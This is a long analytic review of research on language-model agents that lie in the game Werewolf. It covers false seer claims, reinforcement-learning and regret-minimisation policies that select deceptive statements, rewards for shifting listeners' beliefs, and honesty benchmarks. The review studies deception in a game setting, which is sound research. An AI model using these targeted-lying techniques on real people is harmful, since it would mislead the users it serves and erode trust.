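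The designers had prescribed the confession, though it looks like a clever response to a new audience. The possessed agent that Tanaka and colleagues built for the 2026 contest follows a similar rule. In this three-player situation, a special prompt bypasses its usual process for choosing what to say. In both cases, the designers had already worked out that the werewolf's side would have a majority.

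Just after confessing that it is the werewolf, Agent 1 returns to its cover story and announces that it is voting for the villager "because I suspect they're a Werewolf". This may be because a weaker model, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote the voting declarations, while gpt-4-turbo wrote the rest.

In the other game, played without such a rule, the werewolf, the possessed and a villager again remain on the second day. The possessed insists that it is the seer, and the werewolf criticizes it for pushing that claim too hard, although the claim had helped the werewolf survive. The possessed and the villager then vote out the werewolf, and the village wins.

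Both losers had enough information to avoid this. The werewolf, Agent 5, knew that the real seer's accusation was true, so it could infer that Agent 2's rival claim was false and, because it favoured the werewolf, most likely came from the possessed. Agent 2, the possessed, knew that its own claim was false, so it could infer that the other claimant was probably the real seer and that Agent 5 was probably the werewolf. Neither used this information when it mattered. Agent 2 kept telling a lie meant for the villagers, even though its partner was now among the listeners.

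Someone on George's side made a similar mistake, misjudging who was on it. Since his two surviving opponents were both villagers, one of Mei and Midori must have been the seer and the other the possessed. After the vote against Mei, George killed Midori. Either Mei was the possessed and had accused her own werewolf, or Midori was and George had killed an ally who could have given him a majority the next day. I cannot tell which from the printed excerpt.

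These are single games that the designers chose to print, and most had copies of one team's agent in every seat. They are too few to show how models usually behave. In these games, the liar sometimes invents a result at random and sometimes bases it on a guess about who the seer is. The models fit their later justifications to the conversation more closely than they fit the results. No liar clearly chooses a result because of what an ordinary villager suspects, as Farid would if he cleared Edith to win her vote.

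### When a werewolf should pose as a villager

Farid could also claim to be an ordinary villager instead of the seer. This draws less attention, and he doesn't have to invent a new result every morning. He also avoids directly contradicting the real seer and, in Game Arena, being exposed after a false accusation succeeds.

A werewolf's choice whether to claim to be the seer depends heavily on what the real seer has found. A werewolf whom the seer has correctly named may have little to lose by making a counter-claim, especially if it is the only werewolf. If the seer has only cleared another player, the werewolf can still hide among the rest. This may be why an exposed werewolf fights back under the rule in *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent*, while a werewolf under ordinary suspicion avoids drawing attention under the criteria of Nakamori and colleagues.

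Experiments with older programs give only limited guidance. In *Research into a Werewolf Game AI Based on Strategies Used by Human Players*, Ito and Grimbergen (2017) took two tactics from logs of human games and added them to a werewolf agent. Inviting the other players to vote for it raised the agent's win rate by 5%. Falsely claiming to be a villager did not change the win rate, though they caution that this does not prove the tactic useless. In *Simulation of Strategic Evolution in 5-player Werewolf*, Takeda and Toriumi (2019) simulated strategies evolving against one another and found none that always dominated.

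That second result fits the formula for belief in a claim. Villagers should trust a seer claim when werewolves rarely make one falsely, which makes posing as the seer attractive. As more werewolves do it, villagers should trust the claim less, and hiding becomes more attractive. To choose between the two, a werewolf would have to know how these particular villagers treat seer claims, which a fixed rule doesn't take into account.

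Deep Wolf, an early language-based agent, was better at some kinds of lying than others. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) describes how it played the five-player game against people. The agent used about 100 lines for each role, taken from human games, rather than composing its own speeches. At each turn, it chose the line or action that a trained model rated most likely to lead to a win.

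Shibata and colleagues trained this model on 32 games. They rewrote each game from all five players' viewpoints and swapped the other players' numbers in all 24 possible ways, which produced 3,840 training logs. This taught the model that a player's number has no meaning in itself, but it added no new conversations. The model also confused its own role and number, so they trained a separate version for each combination of the four roles and five numbers.

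| Role | Deep Wolf's win rate | Average human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Betrayer (the possessed) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Werewolf | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Seer | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Deep Wolf matched the average human as a villager or a betrayer but did much worse as a werewolf or a seer. Shibata and colleagues do not report how many games each win rate is based on, and a rate of 0.29 could come from as few as two wins in seven. The pattern is still plausible, because a betrayer can survive exposure or even benefit from it, while a werewolf has to avoid being voted out and a seer has to win the others' trust. Recycled lines may be enough to cause confusion but not to answer a specific accusation.

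Deep Wolf won its printed game as a werewolf without ever claiming to be the seer. On the first day, the real seer claimed the role and cleared another player, and nobody made a counter-claim. Deep Wolf called itself a villager and cast suspicion on others. It twice used the same sentence about whom to vote out, changing only the player's number, and it announced a vote for one player before voting for another. The village still voted out an innocent player that day. On the second day, the seer correctly named Deep Wolf as the werewolf, but the human betrayer then revealed himself and joined Deep Wolf in voting out the seer.

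### How often models make the claim

There may be no good measure of how often different models falsely claim to be the seer, as a search found no rate for any model. Without such rates, the value f = 0.3 in the formula is only an illustration, and we cannot tell whether newer models use the lie more often or more selectively than older ones.

Contest results don't show how often false seer claims work. In the 2024 English track, the agent described in *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game* won 7 of its 11 games as the werewolf and 7 of 14 as the possessed. Even the second figure is a poor measure of its false seer claims, because the possessed wins or loses together with a werewolf that another team may control. A proper count would also need to exclude claims that the program had scripted.

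*BeHonest* (2024) tests whether a model playing a werewolf lies in a fixed situation, in which the seer says that a check has identified it as a werewolf. The test counts a reply as honest if the model admits to being a werewolf, but it doesn't separate a simple denial from a false claim to be the seer. It could therefore record a high rate of lying for a model that never makes that claim.

Rating speeches has a similar weakness. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) lists pretending to be the seer as one of a werewolf's reasonable disguises in its criteria for ranking speeches. A model could do well on this part of the ranking by making a familiar claim, regardless of who was listening.

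In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting false claims to be the seer. They analysed 5,404 public speeches from 150 Chinese-language games between 12 models, and labelled a werewolf's speech "fake-seer" if it contained at least one of 20 words associated with the seer. The label doesn't establish that the werewolf claimed the role, because a speech that only discussed another player's claim could easily receive it too.

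With these labels, simple text classifiers distinguished the "fake-seer" speeches from those of real seers about 90% to 93% of the time. The classifiers may be detecting what players in different roles tend to discuss, rather than signs of lying. A similar classifier distinguished the village's special roles from ordinary villagers about 90% of the time, and that comparison involves no werewolves. Speeches from the same game could also appear in both the training and the test data, which may have inflated the accuracy.

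Cui and colleagues have released the raw logs, so someone could read the werewolves' speeches and calculate the share of games in which each model, playing as a werewolf, claimed to be the seer. It would be useful to calculate this separately according to whether another player had already claimed the role or accused the model. The reader could also record which player each invented check concerned and what that player had said beforehand.

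## Reinforcement learning that chooses among candidate statements

In the contest games, some liars followed a script that a designer had written, and others told whatever lie the language model produced. Reinforcement learning is another way to produce a lie. An agent plays many games, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. Xu and colleagues built such an agent in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, the source of the basic seven-player rules. On each turn, a language model writes several possible statements, and a separately trained policy picks one. The paper first appeared in 2023, and Xu and colleagues presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

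### Intrinsic bias

The design is meant to address what Xu and colleagues call intrinsic bias, a language model's tendency to favour certain actions even when the game gives no reason to. They attribute this to its training data. They had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. In every game, its responses correctly gave equal probabilities as the best strategy, but it still favoured Rock. If a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one, an opponent who always plays Paper averages P(Rock) − P(Scissors) points per game, which is zero against a player who chooses each option with equal probability.

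Werewolf has similar situations. In the earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues describe a final night with one werewolf, the seer and the doctor, who all know one another's roles. The werewolf wins if it kills either opponent, but if the doctor protects the player it attacks, the other two can vote the werewolf out in the morning. A werewolf that chooses at random wins half the time, whatever the doctor does. In ten trials, gpt-3.5-turbo chose to kill the doctor nine times. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, and a doctor who knew this could protect itself and usually survive.

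The bias also affects what players say. Models playing werewolves usually try to stay unnoticed, while models playing the seer hesitate to share their information. Opponents can learn to exploit these habits.

Training can correct an agent's habit without making it adapt its lies to what its listeners believe. Suppose that at a certain point in the game, Farid's program poses as the seer 5% of the time, and training raises this to 30%. His lies become harder to predict. But if the rate is 30% whether Edith suspects Farid or Dev, then P(L | h, d) and P(L | h, d′) are still equal, and he is only using a better mix of stock tactics. That mix could still be very effective against opponents who look for patterns.

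### How the agent prepares its candidates

Before each decision, the agent sorts what it has observed into facts, potential truths and potential deceptions. Announcements, votes and its own night actions are facts. Other players' statements go into one of the remaining groups, depending on the speaker's reliability. To calculate this, the language model guesses the speaker's role and rates its confidence c from 5, a pure guess, to 10, complete certainty. The reliability r is then

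r = 11 − c if the guessed role is werewolf,
r = c for any other role.

A suspected werewolf scores at most 6, which is never enough for the agent to treat its statements as potentially true.

The model also has to cite evidence for each guess. The program removes uncited statements from the record, then re-sorts the rest using the new reliability scores. The cycle repeats whenever new information arrives.

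This procedure suits a villager, who needs to know whom to believe, better than a werewolf. Farid, a werewolf, knows that Carla is not one. But if he guesses that she is the seer with a confidence of only 6, the program files her remarks as potential deceptions. He would also need to remember Edith's threat to vote for him if he wanted to win her over. But the threat is poor evidence of her role, so the model may not cite it, and the program would then delete it.

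The language model next writes the candidates, each with its own private reasoning. For votes and night actions, it responds to a single prompt with several actions that follow different strategies. For statements, it writes one candidate at a time and is told to make each new one strategically different from the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues found that this slower method produced better and more varied statements. The three werewolf statements discussed in the first section came from this step: a false seer claim, an accusation against two other players, and a decision to hold back.

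The policy can only choose from this list, so it cannot improve a clumsy lie or use one that the model never proposes. Xu, Gu and colleagues later described limited exploration of possible statements as a common weakness of existing agents, and trained with clusters of statements instead (*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, 2025).

### Training the policy

A model from OpenAI, text-embedding-ada-002, converts the agent's observation and each candidate into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The policy compares them using attention, an operation that scores how strongly pieces of input relate to each other. In outline, if candidate i has score uᵢ, the policy chooses it with probability

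exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_N)],

where N is the number of candidates. Training adjusts the scores with MAPPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for games with several learners. The same lie can get a high score in one conversation and a low score in another, so nothing in this design rules out listener tracking. But an embedding compresses a long record into a fixed number of values, and it may lose details such as who suspects whom.

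According to the earlier version of the paper, each winner receives 100 points and each loser loses 100. Smaller rewards speed up training. The werewolves gain 5 points for a kill or when the village votes out an innocent player, and lose 5 when it votes out a werewolf. They also gain 1 point for each vote against an innocent player and lose 1 for each vote against a werewolf.

No reward depends directly on what a werewolf says. But if a lie moves Edith's vote from Farid to Carla, the werewolves score 2 points more from that vote alone, and even more if the switch changes who is eliminated. Training could therefore favour lies that work on particular listeners, if the policy's input distinguishes them.

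The agent trains with and against copies of itself, its past checkpoints, and six language-model agents with fixed styles. Three of the six use the werewolf styles from the first section: the quiet follower, the active contributor who poses as a villager looking for werewolves, and the aggressive accuser who tries to create chaos and divert suspicion.

The listeners that a werewolf meets in training include three styles of village-side player. One hides its role to gather information, another reveals its role once it has learned something crucial, and the last has no special instruction. They differ in how much they disclose, so the policy could learn to respond to disclosures. None is instructed to be more trusting or suspicious than the others, so the policy has less opportunity to learn which lies suit which kind of villager.

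### What changed in the agent's choices

Xu and colleagues compared the trained agent with one that deduces roles but writes only one action and has no policy. They measured how often each agent took each action in three situations.

On the first night, werewolves have no information about the others and should choose their victim at random. The untrained agent was biased towards killing Player 0, so a doctor who always protected Player 0 could exploit this bias. The trained agent spread its choices almost evenly.

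The doctor also knows nothing on the first night, but should protect itself. If the werewolves choose evenly among the five players on the village side, the doctor is the target with probability 1/5. As far as the doctor knows, any other player is on the village side with probability 4/6, and so is the target with probability 4/6 × 1/5, or about 0.13. The untrained agent protected itself with probability 0.62, and training raised this to 0.94. On these assumptions, the chance of preventing the first death rises only from about 17.5% to 19.6%, so this change can explain little of any improvement in win rate.

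In the third situation, two players claim to be the seer and a villager has to vote. The untrained agent abstained with probability 0.69, although abstaining usually helps the werewolves. The trained agent abstained much less often, and it voted for the impostor more often than for the real seer.

The policy made the doctor's choice more predictable, so it did not simply become more random. However, none of the three situations involves a werewolf choosing a lie. In the first two, there is nothing to learn about the other players, so the best policy ignores them. In the third, a villager must consider what others have said to decide whom to believe.

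The policy also improved other language models' play without further training. In the earlier version of the paper, it raised win rates from 0.18 to 0.23 in a six-player game and from 0.27 to 0.30 in an eight-player game, although Xu and colleagues had trained it only on seven-player games. These small gains are what one would expect if the policy had learned broad preferences, such as voting instead of abstaining. But a useful way of responding to listeners might also carry over, so the transfer does not show what the policy learned.

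### Win rates and the effect of the policy

Xu and colleagues ran a tournament that paired their trained agent and four others in every combination. Each pairing consisted of 100 games, with five copies of one agent as the village and two copies of the other as the werewolves. The trained agent had the highest win rate on both sides against every opponent.

The opponents included the prompted agent from *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, adapted to the new rules, and ReAct, which prompts the model with the raw game history to produce reasoning and an action. A third, ReCon, came from the related game Avalon. It plans from its own point of view and then revises the plan from the other players' point of view, which is close to listener tracking. It still did worse than the trained agent. Xu and colleagues had to change ReCon's prompts for Werewolf, so it may not have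 performed at its best, but an agent can evidently win more often without an explicit step for considering its listeners.

They then removed the agent's parts one after another and had each reduced version play against the complete agent:

| Version of the agent | Win rate as village | Win rate as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Language model chooses among the candidates | 0.23 | 0.61 |
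| Language model writes only one action | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| No role deduction either | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When the language model itself chose among several candidate statements, it did no better than with a single candidate. Xu and colleagues explain that the model returned to the same preferences even when it had other options. Having more lies available therefore helped a werewolf little until the reinforcement-learning policy chose among them.

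Role deduction added 7 percentage points to the werewolves' win rate, compared with 9 for the policy. Deduction is closer to listener tracking because it estimates who holds the secret roles. But it also guides the choice of whom to kill, and the win rate does not separate that benefit from the benefit of choosing better lies. The reported errors of 2 to 5 points are also too large to reliably rank the two parts by importance.

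Training the policy only by self-play gave win rates of 0.26 as the village and 0.66 as werewolves, each 4 points lower than training with varied opponents. This is weak evidence that varied opponents help, since the reported errors range from 2 to 4 points.

The earlier version of the paper also tests agents that say nothing during discussions. When copies of the complete agent were silenced, their win rate against the complete agent fell from 0.30 to 0.06. The complete agent's win rate as the village is also 0.30, so the silenced copies appear to be villagers who could no longer share information. Much of a werewolf's success may therefore depend on how well the villagers use their discussion, whatever the werewolf says in it.

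### A baseline with 13 preset actions

The remaining opponent in the tournament, Atomic, also learned by reinforcement, but its policy first picked one of 13 preset actions, such as "target Player 0" or "claim to be the Seer", and the language model then wrote a statement to match. The idea came from Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, which selects from a defined set of actions before it writes messages.

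For example, Farid could falsely claim to be the seer and either accuse Carla or clear Edith. Both claims match the same preset action, so Atomic's policy would have to leave the choice between them to the language model. The complete agent could have the two claims as separate candidates, and its policy could learn when each one works.

Against the trained werewolves, a village of Atomic agents won 26% of its games, and a village of trained agents won 30%. The 4-point gap could easily be chance, because a win rate near 30% over 100 games has a standard error of almost 5 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing among finished statements, because Atomic's policy works from the raw history without the role deductions. It therefore gives little reason to think that choosing among finished statements accounts for much of the complete agent's success.

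Preset actions make lying easier to study. An experimenter could read the frequency of false seer claims (f in the earlier formula) directly from the policy's probabilities and see whether a villager's remark changed it. With free-form candidates, the experimenter would first have to decide which statements count as seer claims.

### Games with people

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people and randomly assigned them to two kinds of game. A single AI or human player joined six copies of the trained agent in one kind and six people in the other. Everyone played ten games in a row, and the people knew which players were AI. The table gives win rates, with the reported errors in parentheses.

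| Player being tested | Village, with six agents | Werewolf, with six agents | Village, with six people | Werewolf, with six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 0.25 (0.03) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.29 (0.06) | 0.54 (0.08) |
| Trained agent | 0.30 (0.03) | 0.70 (0.03) | 0.36 (0.05) | 0.67 (0.06) |
| Human | 0.28 (0.06) | 0.67 (0.08) | 0.38 (0.07) | 0.66 (0.08) |

Playing with six people, the trained agent won 67% of its games as a werewolf, and a human in the same position won 66%. Xu and colleagues call this human-level play. If the errors are standard errors and the two results are independent, the 1-point difference has a standard error of 10 points, so the agent could be almost 20 points worse than a human or about 20 points better. Training appears to have raised the werewolf's win rate from 54% to 67%, but that difference also has a standard error of about 10 points. The trained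 agent did better than the untrained one in all four columns, which is more persuasive than any single comparison.

A werewolf wins or loses with its partner, who in these games was a person, so the agent could have won by staying quiet while its partner lied. The human players also knew which player was the AI and may have treated it differently, perhaps by ignoring its claims or voting it out to simplify the game. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt the agent. A trial in which people did not know which player was the AI would better test whether its lies were convincing.

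The earlier version of the paper reports a more informative result from 80 people who each played ten games with six agents. Against the simplest werewolves, which had none of the three components, people on the village side won an average of 30% of their first three games and 57% of their last three. Against the trained werewolves, their win rate rose less, from 20% to 33%. It rose by the same 13 points, from 27% to 40%, against werewolves that had varied candidates but no policy.

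People seem to have learned the habits of the simplest werewolves. Xu and colleagues conclude that the complete agent is harder to exploit. This is plausible, but the gains were equal, so the policy may not be the reason. A werewolf's habits can be hard to learn either because it mixes its tactics well or because it adapts to whoever is listening. The samples are also small. If the 80 players were spread evenly over the eight conditions, each three-game average comes from 30 games and has a standard error of 7 to 9 points.

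### Lies in the printed examples

An appendix gives examples of what Xu and colleagues call emergent behaviours. In the most elaborate lie, the agent is a werewolf and the last to speak. It notes in its private reasoning that nobody has claimed to be the seer, and that claiming the role could draw attention away from itself. It then announces that it is the seer and that it checked Player 4, who is innocent, and found a werewolf. It also asks the doctor to protect it that night.

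The timing is good because nobody can contradict the claim before the vote. If the doctor believes it, the werewolves' next victim will also be unprotected. But the reasoning mentions only the speaking order and the absence of another claim, both of which are public. It gives no reason for accusing Player 4 in particular. A simple rule to claim the role when speaking last and nobody else has claimed it would produce the same lie.

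The language model wrote the private reasoning along with the candidate statement, before the policy made its choice. The reasoning may explain why the model proposed the lie, but not why the policy selected it. The word "emergent" could suggest that training taught the agent to bluff, but the language model could already write such a lie. Training may only have changed how often the agent used it.

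In another example, the seer has accused the agent's partner, Player 6. The agent votes against Player 6 because suspicion is already high and defending a partner would look bad. Here the agent does respond to what the villagers believe, but to their overall suspicion rather than to any one villager's opinion. Voting with the majority against a doomed partner is also a familiar tactic.

Some lies fail because of simpler mistakes. A werewolf sometimes reveals its role by accident because the model writes its private reasoning and its public statement in one response and confuses the two. At other times it claims to be the doctor on the first day, then says on the second that it has no information from the night. Xu and colleagues report that choosing among candidates reduces these mistakes, and they suggest writing the reasoning and the statement in separate calls to the model.

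The paper also prints two complete games between agents, presumably copies of the trained one. In the game that the village wins, the werewolves attack Player 0 on the first night, but the doctor prevents the death. The next morning the seer says that Player 0 is innocent. Player 2, a werewolf, answers that this "doesn't mean they are completely innocent". Player 2 knew whom the werewolves had attacked, so it could have worked out that the doctor, who was Player 0, knew that Player 0 was innocent. A werewolf that kept track of what other players secretly knew would probably have cast doubt on somebody else.

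The others vote Player 2 out, and on the second day the seer correctly names Player 3, the remaining werewolf. Player 3 would risk almost nothing by claiming to be the seer, but it calls itself a villager and says that its accuser is either a werewolf or a seer who "made a mistake". A seer's check cannot be wrong under these rules. All five other players vote against Player 3.

In the game that the werewolves win, Player 4 wins without an elaborate lie. It calls itself a villager on the first day and mostly asks everyone to look for inconsistencies on the second. The doctor then names Players 3 and 4 as suspects, and both vote to eliminate the doctor. The seer abstains, so the vote passes two to one. Player 4 may have expected Player 3, an innocent villager, to turn on their common accuser, which would be a good use of listener tracking. It may equally have simply voted against the player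 who threatened it.

In a third printed game, six people play with one AI, and a person tells the lie best suited to its listener. The real seer, Player 1, has named Player 0 as a werewolf. The other werewolf, Player 4, then claims to be the seer and says he checked Player 5, the AI, and found it was not a werewolf. The AI speaks next. It supports Player 4, mentions that he has confirmed its innocence, and urges the others to vote out the real seer.

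Farid could have told this lie to win Edith's vote. The log does not include Player 4's thoughts, so he may have chosen Player 5 because it was the AI, because it spoke next, or for no particular reason. Player 6, a human villager, points out that a werewolf posing as the seer could clear someone to win their trust. The AI votes for Player 6, but the village votes out Player 0. The AI is the doctor, and that night it protects Player 4.

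## Training agents on named or clustered speech strategies

The agent in those games chose among statements that its language model had just written, so its options changed at every turn. Other designs use a fixed set of moves, such as posing as the seer or defending a partner. A program translates what the players say into these moves, the agent learns to choose well among them, and a language model turns the chosen move back into speech. Every lie is therefore a stock tactic. The choice of tactic can still depend on what other players have said, but only on the details that the translation keeps. If Edith's threat to vote for Farid and a threat to vote for Dev both become "accuses somebody", the choice cannot depend on which player was threatened.

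### Sorting a model's statements into clusters

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu and colleagues derive the moves from the language model's own statements. They apply their method, latent space policy optimization, to the seven-player game using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

Copies of the model first play 1,000 games. At each speaking turn, the model writes three statements that are meant to differ in strategy, and the program plays one at random. The k-means algorithm then groups each role's statements by their embeddings, assigning each one to the cluster whose average embedding is nearest. Xu and colleagues set the number of clusters in advance, at three for werewolves and two for each other role.

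The three werewolf clusters had recognisable meanings. In the largest, the werewolf hides its role or claims to be a villager. In a smaller one, it poses as the seer or the doctor. In the third, it accidentally reveals that it is a werewolf. The seer has two clusters, one in which it stays silent about its role and one in which it reveals its role and what it has learned.

Replacing every statement with its cluster gives a much smaller game. Night actions and votes stay as they are because there are few of them. The policy's input includes the player's role, its night actions and the clusters of earlier statements.

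In this smaller game, Carla's two options have different labels, so the labels show Farid's policy whether she has revealed herself as the seer. They probably don't show whom Edith suspects, because there are only two clusters for everything a villager might say, and two versions of Edith's remark that differ in a single name are likely to get the same label. If they do, P(L | h, d) and P(L | h, d′) are equal for the policy, at least until Edith votes.

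### Solving the smaller game

To find a good policy, Xu and colleagues use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method known from poker programs. The regret for a move is how much better a player would have done by choosing it than by following the current strategy. "Counterfactual" refers to how CFR weights each situation, which is by the probability that the other players' choices lead to it. After each pass through the game, the total regret for move a changes as follows:

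Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a, σₜ) − u(σₜ).

Here σₜ is the current strategy, u(σₜ) is its expected payoff, and u(a, σₜ) is the payoff if the player chooses a at this point and nothing else changes. The next strategy picks each move in proportion to its regret, ignoring moves with negative regret:

σₜ₊₁(a) = max(0, Rₜ(a)) / Σ_b max(0, Rₜ(b)).

If no move has positive regret, the player chooses evenly.

Suppose Farid's regrets are 30 for posing as a villager, 10 for posing as the seer and −50 for revealing himself. He then poses as a villager 75% of the time and as the seer 25% of the time. On the next pass, posing as a villager would bring −10 points and posing as the seer 30, so his mixture is worth 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0. The two regrets become 20 and 40, and he now poses as the seer two thirds of the time. If the villagers learn to distrust seer claims, the payoff from that lie falls and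 he shifts back toward posing as a villager.

The game has too many situations to visit them all, so a neural network estimates the regrets from sampled games and short searches. Xu and colleagues describe the resulting policies as near-optimal. But CFR's standard guarantee covers games between two players with opposed interests, and this game has seven players with separate private information who form two sides, so the policy's quality has to be judged by its results.

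### Tuning the model and repeating the cycle

Solving the game shows which clusters of statements are good, but the language model still has to produce statements from those clusters. Xu and colleagues tune it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model departs from its original behavior.

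The pairs come from the recorded games, where the model wrote three statements at every turn. The program looks up each statement's cluster and ranks the three by regret. The paper says that lower regret is preferred, but under the update rule a high regret marks a move that would have done better. This is probably a slip or a reversed sign, since training on the worse moves would be unlikely to produce the reported improvement.

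The tuned model reads the full conversation, so it can respond to details that the clusters omit, such as whom Edith has threatened. But DPO does not reward it for doing so, because two conversations that look identical in the smaller game produce the same ranking of clusters, even if the villagers said different things.

The cycle repeats because the first clusters contain only the kinds of statements the original model tended to make, so CFR cannot choose a bluff that never appeared in the 1,000 games. After tuning, the model writes different statements, and a new set of games can reveal new clusters.

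By later rounds, the accidental confessions had disappeared. In one new cluster, the werewolf posed as the seer and invented a check. In another, it defended its partner and directed suspicion at someone else. The seer's new clusters included accusing a werewolf directly and hiding its role while protecting players it had cleared. Xu and colleagues add one cluster per role in every round, so the number of clusters is not itself evidence of growing variety. The change in their content is more informative, but it does not show that the werewolf picked its scapegoat with any listener in mind.

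To measure progress, Xu and colleagues had the agent from each round play 100 games against the agent from the third round. They also asked the players to guess one another's roles before each vote. The table shows the shares of correct guesses and wins, with reported errors in parentheses.

| Round | Werewolves identify the seer | Werewolves identify the doctor | Wins as werewolves | Wins as village |
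|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.54 (0.13) | 0.18 (0.09) |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 (0.09) | 0.23 (0.12) |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 (0.11) | 0.27 (0.11) |

The werewolves' win rate rose by 19 percentage points, but if the reported errors are standard errors, the difference has a standard error of about 17 points. Better lying is only one possible cause, since the werewolves also became better at finding the seer and the doctor.

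An agent that used the first-round policy without tuning, picking a cluster and imitating earlier statements from it, won 63% of its games as werewolves, compared with 70% for the tuned agent. The third-round agent had a smaller lead over the earlier agent, which chose among free-form candidates. Against the same opponent, the third-round agent won 73% as werewolves and the earlier one 69%.

### From a code to a spoken lie

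A cluster label gives little information about whom a statement concerns. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, by researchers at Tencent, uses a much more detailed code. Their game has nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter, who can shoot someone when leaving the game.

The agent has three parts. A language model called the Listener summarises each speech and converts it into a table with an entry for each player and attribute. The entries can record that the speaker calls Player 3 a werewolf, claims a role or plans to vote for Player 6. The Listener does not judge whether these claims are true. A separate network, the Thinker, reads the tables along with the state of the game, chooses night actions and votes, and writes an instruction for the agent's own speech in the same format. Another language model, the Presenter,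 turns the instruction into a speech.

The Tencent researchers illustrate a false seer claim with a werewolf, Player 3, whose partners are Players 6 and 7. Player 8 has claimed to be the seer and accused Player 7, so Player 8 is probably telling the truth. In the paper's format, an instruction for Player 3 could look like this:

```
identities: seer [3], gold water [9], werewolf [8]
actions:    check [3 -> 9]
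```

"Gold water" is players' slang for someone the seer has cleared. In the resulting speech, Player 3 claims to be the seer, says that they checked Player 9 and found them to be good, and says that Player 8 may be a werewolf. The code already contains the claimed role, the invented result and both targets, so the Presenter only adds wording and supporting reasons.

The thoughts that the researchers imagine for Player 3 respond to a disclosure, since the counter-claim is meant to discredit Player 8, but they do not explain the choice to clear Player 9. The code could still express the lie that would suit Edith, because clearing her and clearing Dev are different instructions. It could also record whom she plans to vote for. The Thinker therefore has more of the information needed to track individual listeners than a policy that sees only clusters. However, its network averages its representations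 of the nine players before choosing, so it may lose some detail about who suspects whom.

The Presenter is prompted to firmly believe that it is on the good side, whichever side it is on, and to state its identity first. The Listener then converts the speech back into code. If what the speech says about the speaker doesn't exactly match the Thinker's instruction, the Presenter tries again. After too many failures, a rule-based speech is used instead. The check only tests whether these claims match the instruction, so a lie passes if the Thinker ordered it.

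A printed game shows that following instructions faithfully can also be a liability for a Presenter. On the third day, the instruction for Player 9, a werewolf, lists Players 8 and 9 as werewolves and proposes a vote against Player 6. GPT-4 produced a speech that began "I'm Player 9, and I'm a werewolf". GPT-3.5, given the same instruction, spoke as a villager and left out the proposed vote. By then, two of the four surviving players were werewolves, so the confession may have done little harm.

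### A reward for being believed

The Thinker learned from about 18,800 games between people on a Chinese Werewolf platform. It first imitated the players' actions and the coded content of their speeches. It then trained by reinforcement learning in games between Thinkers, which exchanged coded instructions directly. No language model took part in those games, so the training did not reward any particular wording.

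The rewards do cover the listeners' beliefs. Each Thinker also predicts every player's role, and a werewolf gains points when the good players' predictions about it change. If δ is the total change in the probability they give to a role, the werewolf receives

- 4δ if they come to see it as the seer
- 2δ if they come to see it as the witch
- δ if they come to see it as the hunter or a villager.

Suppose a lie makes four good players each move 20 percentage points of their belief about the speaker from "werewolf" to "seer". Then δ is 0.8 and the reward is 3.2 points, almost as much as the 4 points for winning the game. If the same belief moves to "villager" instead, the reward is 0.8 points.

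This encourages listener tracking more directly than a reward for winning does, because it rewards the werewolf for changing what others believe. But the formula adds up the changes across listeners, so a twenty-point change in Edith's belief counts the same as one in Dev's. A lie that works moderately well on everyone can therefore score as high as one designed for the player with the deciding vote. The Thinker could still learn that certain remarks indicate that a player is easy to persuade.

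The training objective includes a weight, α, for imitating human players. When the researchers let α fall to zero, the werewolves completely stopped claiming to be the seer, despite the fourfold reward, and posed as villagers, which was easier to do successfully. The researchers therefore kept α at 0.01 in the later stages. The rate of false seer claims (f in the earlier formula) depended on this setting, and the werewolves kept making them because they were trained to imitate human players, who make them too. Someone who saw only the finished agent might think it made these claims for strategic reasons, although training without the imitation term would have removed them.

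The Thinker's instructions improved the Presenter's speeches. Ten people who knew the game well checked speeches for obvious errors, such as a werewolf admitting its role. GPT-4's werewolf speeches passed 67% of the time without the Thinker and 96% with it. The researchers found that GPT-4 could deliver a convincing false claim when told to make one, but often failed to plan one itself.

They also compared their agent with two variants. One reduced the code to a single planned action, imitating Cicero, the Diplomacy program. The other had GPT-4 propose three instructions and trained a network to choose among them. When playing as werewolves, the complete agent won 75% of its games, the version that chose among three instructions won 68%, and the single-action version won 48%. An agent apparently wins far less often when the code omits what players say about one another's roles.

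In 200 rounds with one human and eight agents, the human players often suspected the werewolves because they acted as a group, for instance by all voting for the same player, a weakness that other agents had not exploited. The werewolves still won more than 60% of these games.

### Choosing whether to lie, accuse or defend

*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to choose among just six tactics. The game is One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has a single night, a discussion and one vote. The village wins if it votes out at least one werewolf. During the night, some players can swap role cards. The robber, for example, may take another player's card and look at it, which can turn the robber into a werewolf. A player whose card was swapped may therefore be wrong about which side it is on.

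Jin and colleagues first analyse a tiny version that shows mathematically why a speaker should care what listeners believe. Two werewolves know each other, so they know that the third player is the robber. They don't know whether the robber has swapped cards with one of them. Let α (unrelated to the weight above) be the probability they give to "no swap" after the discussion, and suppose they reason alike. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the robber's expected payoff in the equilibrium that Jin and colleagues find is

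1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²), for α between 1/4 and 1/2.

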